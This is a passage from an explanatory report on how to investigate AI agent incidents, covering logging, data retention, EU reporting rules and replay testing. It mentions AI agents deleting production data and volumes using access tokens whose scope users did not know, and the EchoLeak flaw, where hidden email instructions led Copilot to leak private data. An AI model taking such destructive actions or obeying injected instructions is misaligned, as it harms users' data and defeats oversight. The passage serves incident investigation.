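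The framework recommends that developers record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it, how the agent gained access, and any errors. Activity logs may not contain all of this. For example, browser screenshots may not show which settings the user accepted in an earlier session. The framework suggests asking users for such details, including the permissions they gave the agent. Asking the user would not have been enough in the PocketOS case, because Crane did not know what the token allowed. The investigator would have needed Railway's records.

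Replit and Railway changed their systems soon after the incidents, so an auditor who examined them later would have found the repaired settings. If the service that receives a command logs the account, its permissions at that moment and the environment affected, the auditor can still recover the original details after a repair.

A model's inputs and outputs may be kept for less time than the environment's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies not to store this data at all. If a customer discovers a deletion two months later, the database's logs might still show which account was responsible, but the text that led the agent to delete the data may be gone.

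Reporting rules do not necessarily fill these gaps. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to report the chain of events that led to a serious incident and to analyze its root cause. Ezell and his coauthors noted that the EU had not yet described what information the analysis should use. A rule requiring companies to describe the model's outputs, for instance, would not ensure that anyone had recorded what an access token allowed the agent to do.

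Even good records leave the causes of some failures unclear. The framework's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private information by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, investigators could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Under the framework, investigators would use the model's written reasoning to help settle this, although that reasoning may be incomplete.

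None of the public accounts of the three deletions and outages describes a rerun with one fact changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that current testing tools offer little support for replaying the random elements of an agent's run. Railway could still run a simple test by sending the recorded delete command to a test volume, using a token with narrower permissions, to see whether its system rejected it. To explain the agent's decision, an investigator would have to recreate the credential problem in a test account and run the agent many times, with and without the token file. Without a token, the agent might have asked Crane for help or looked for another way to delete the volume.
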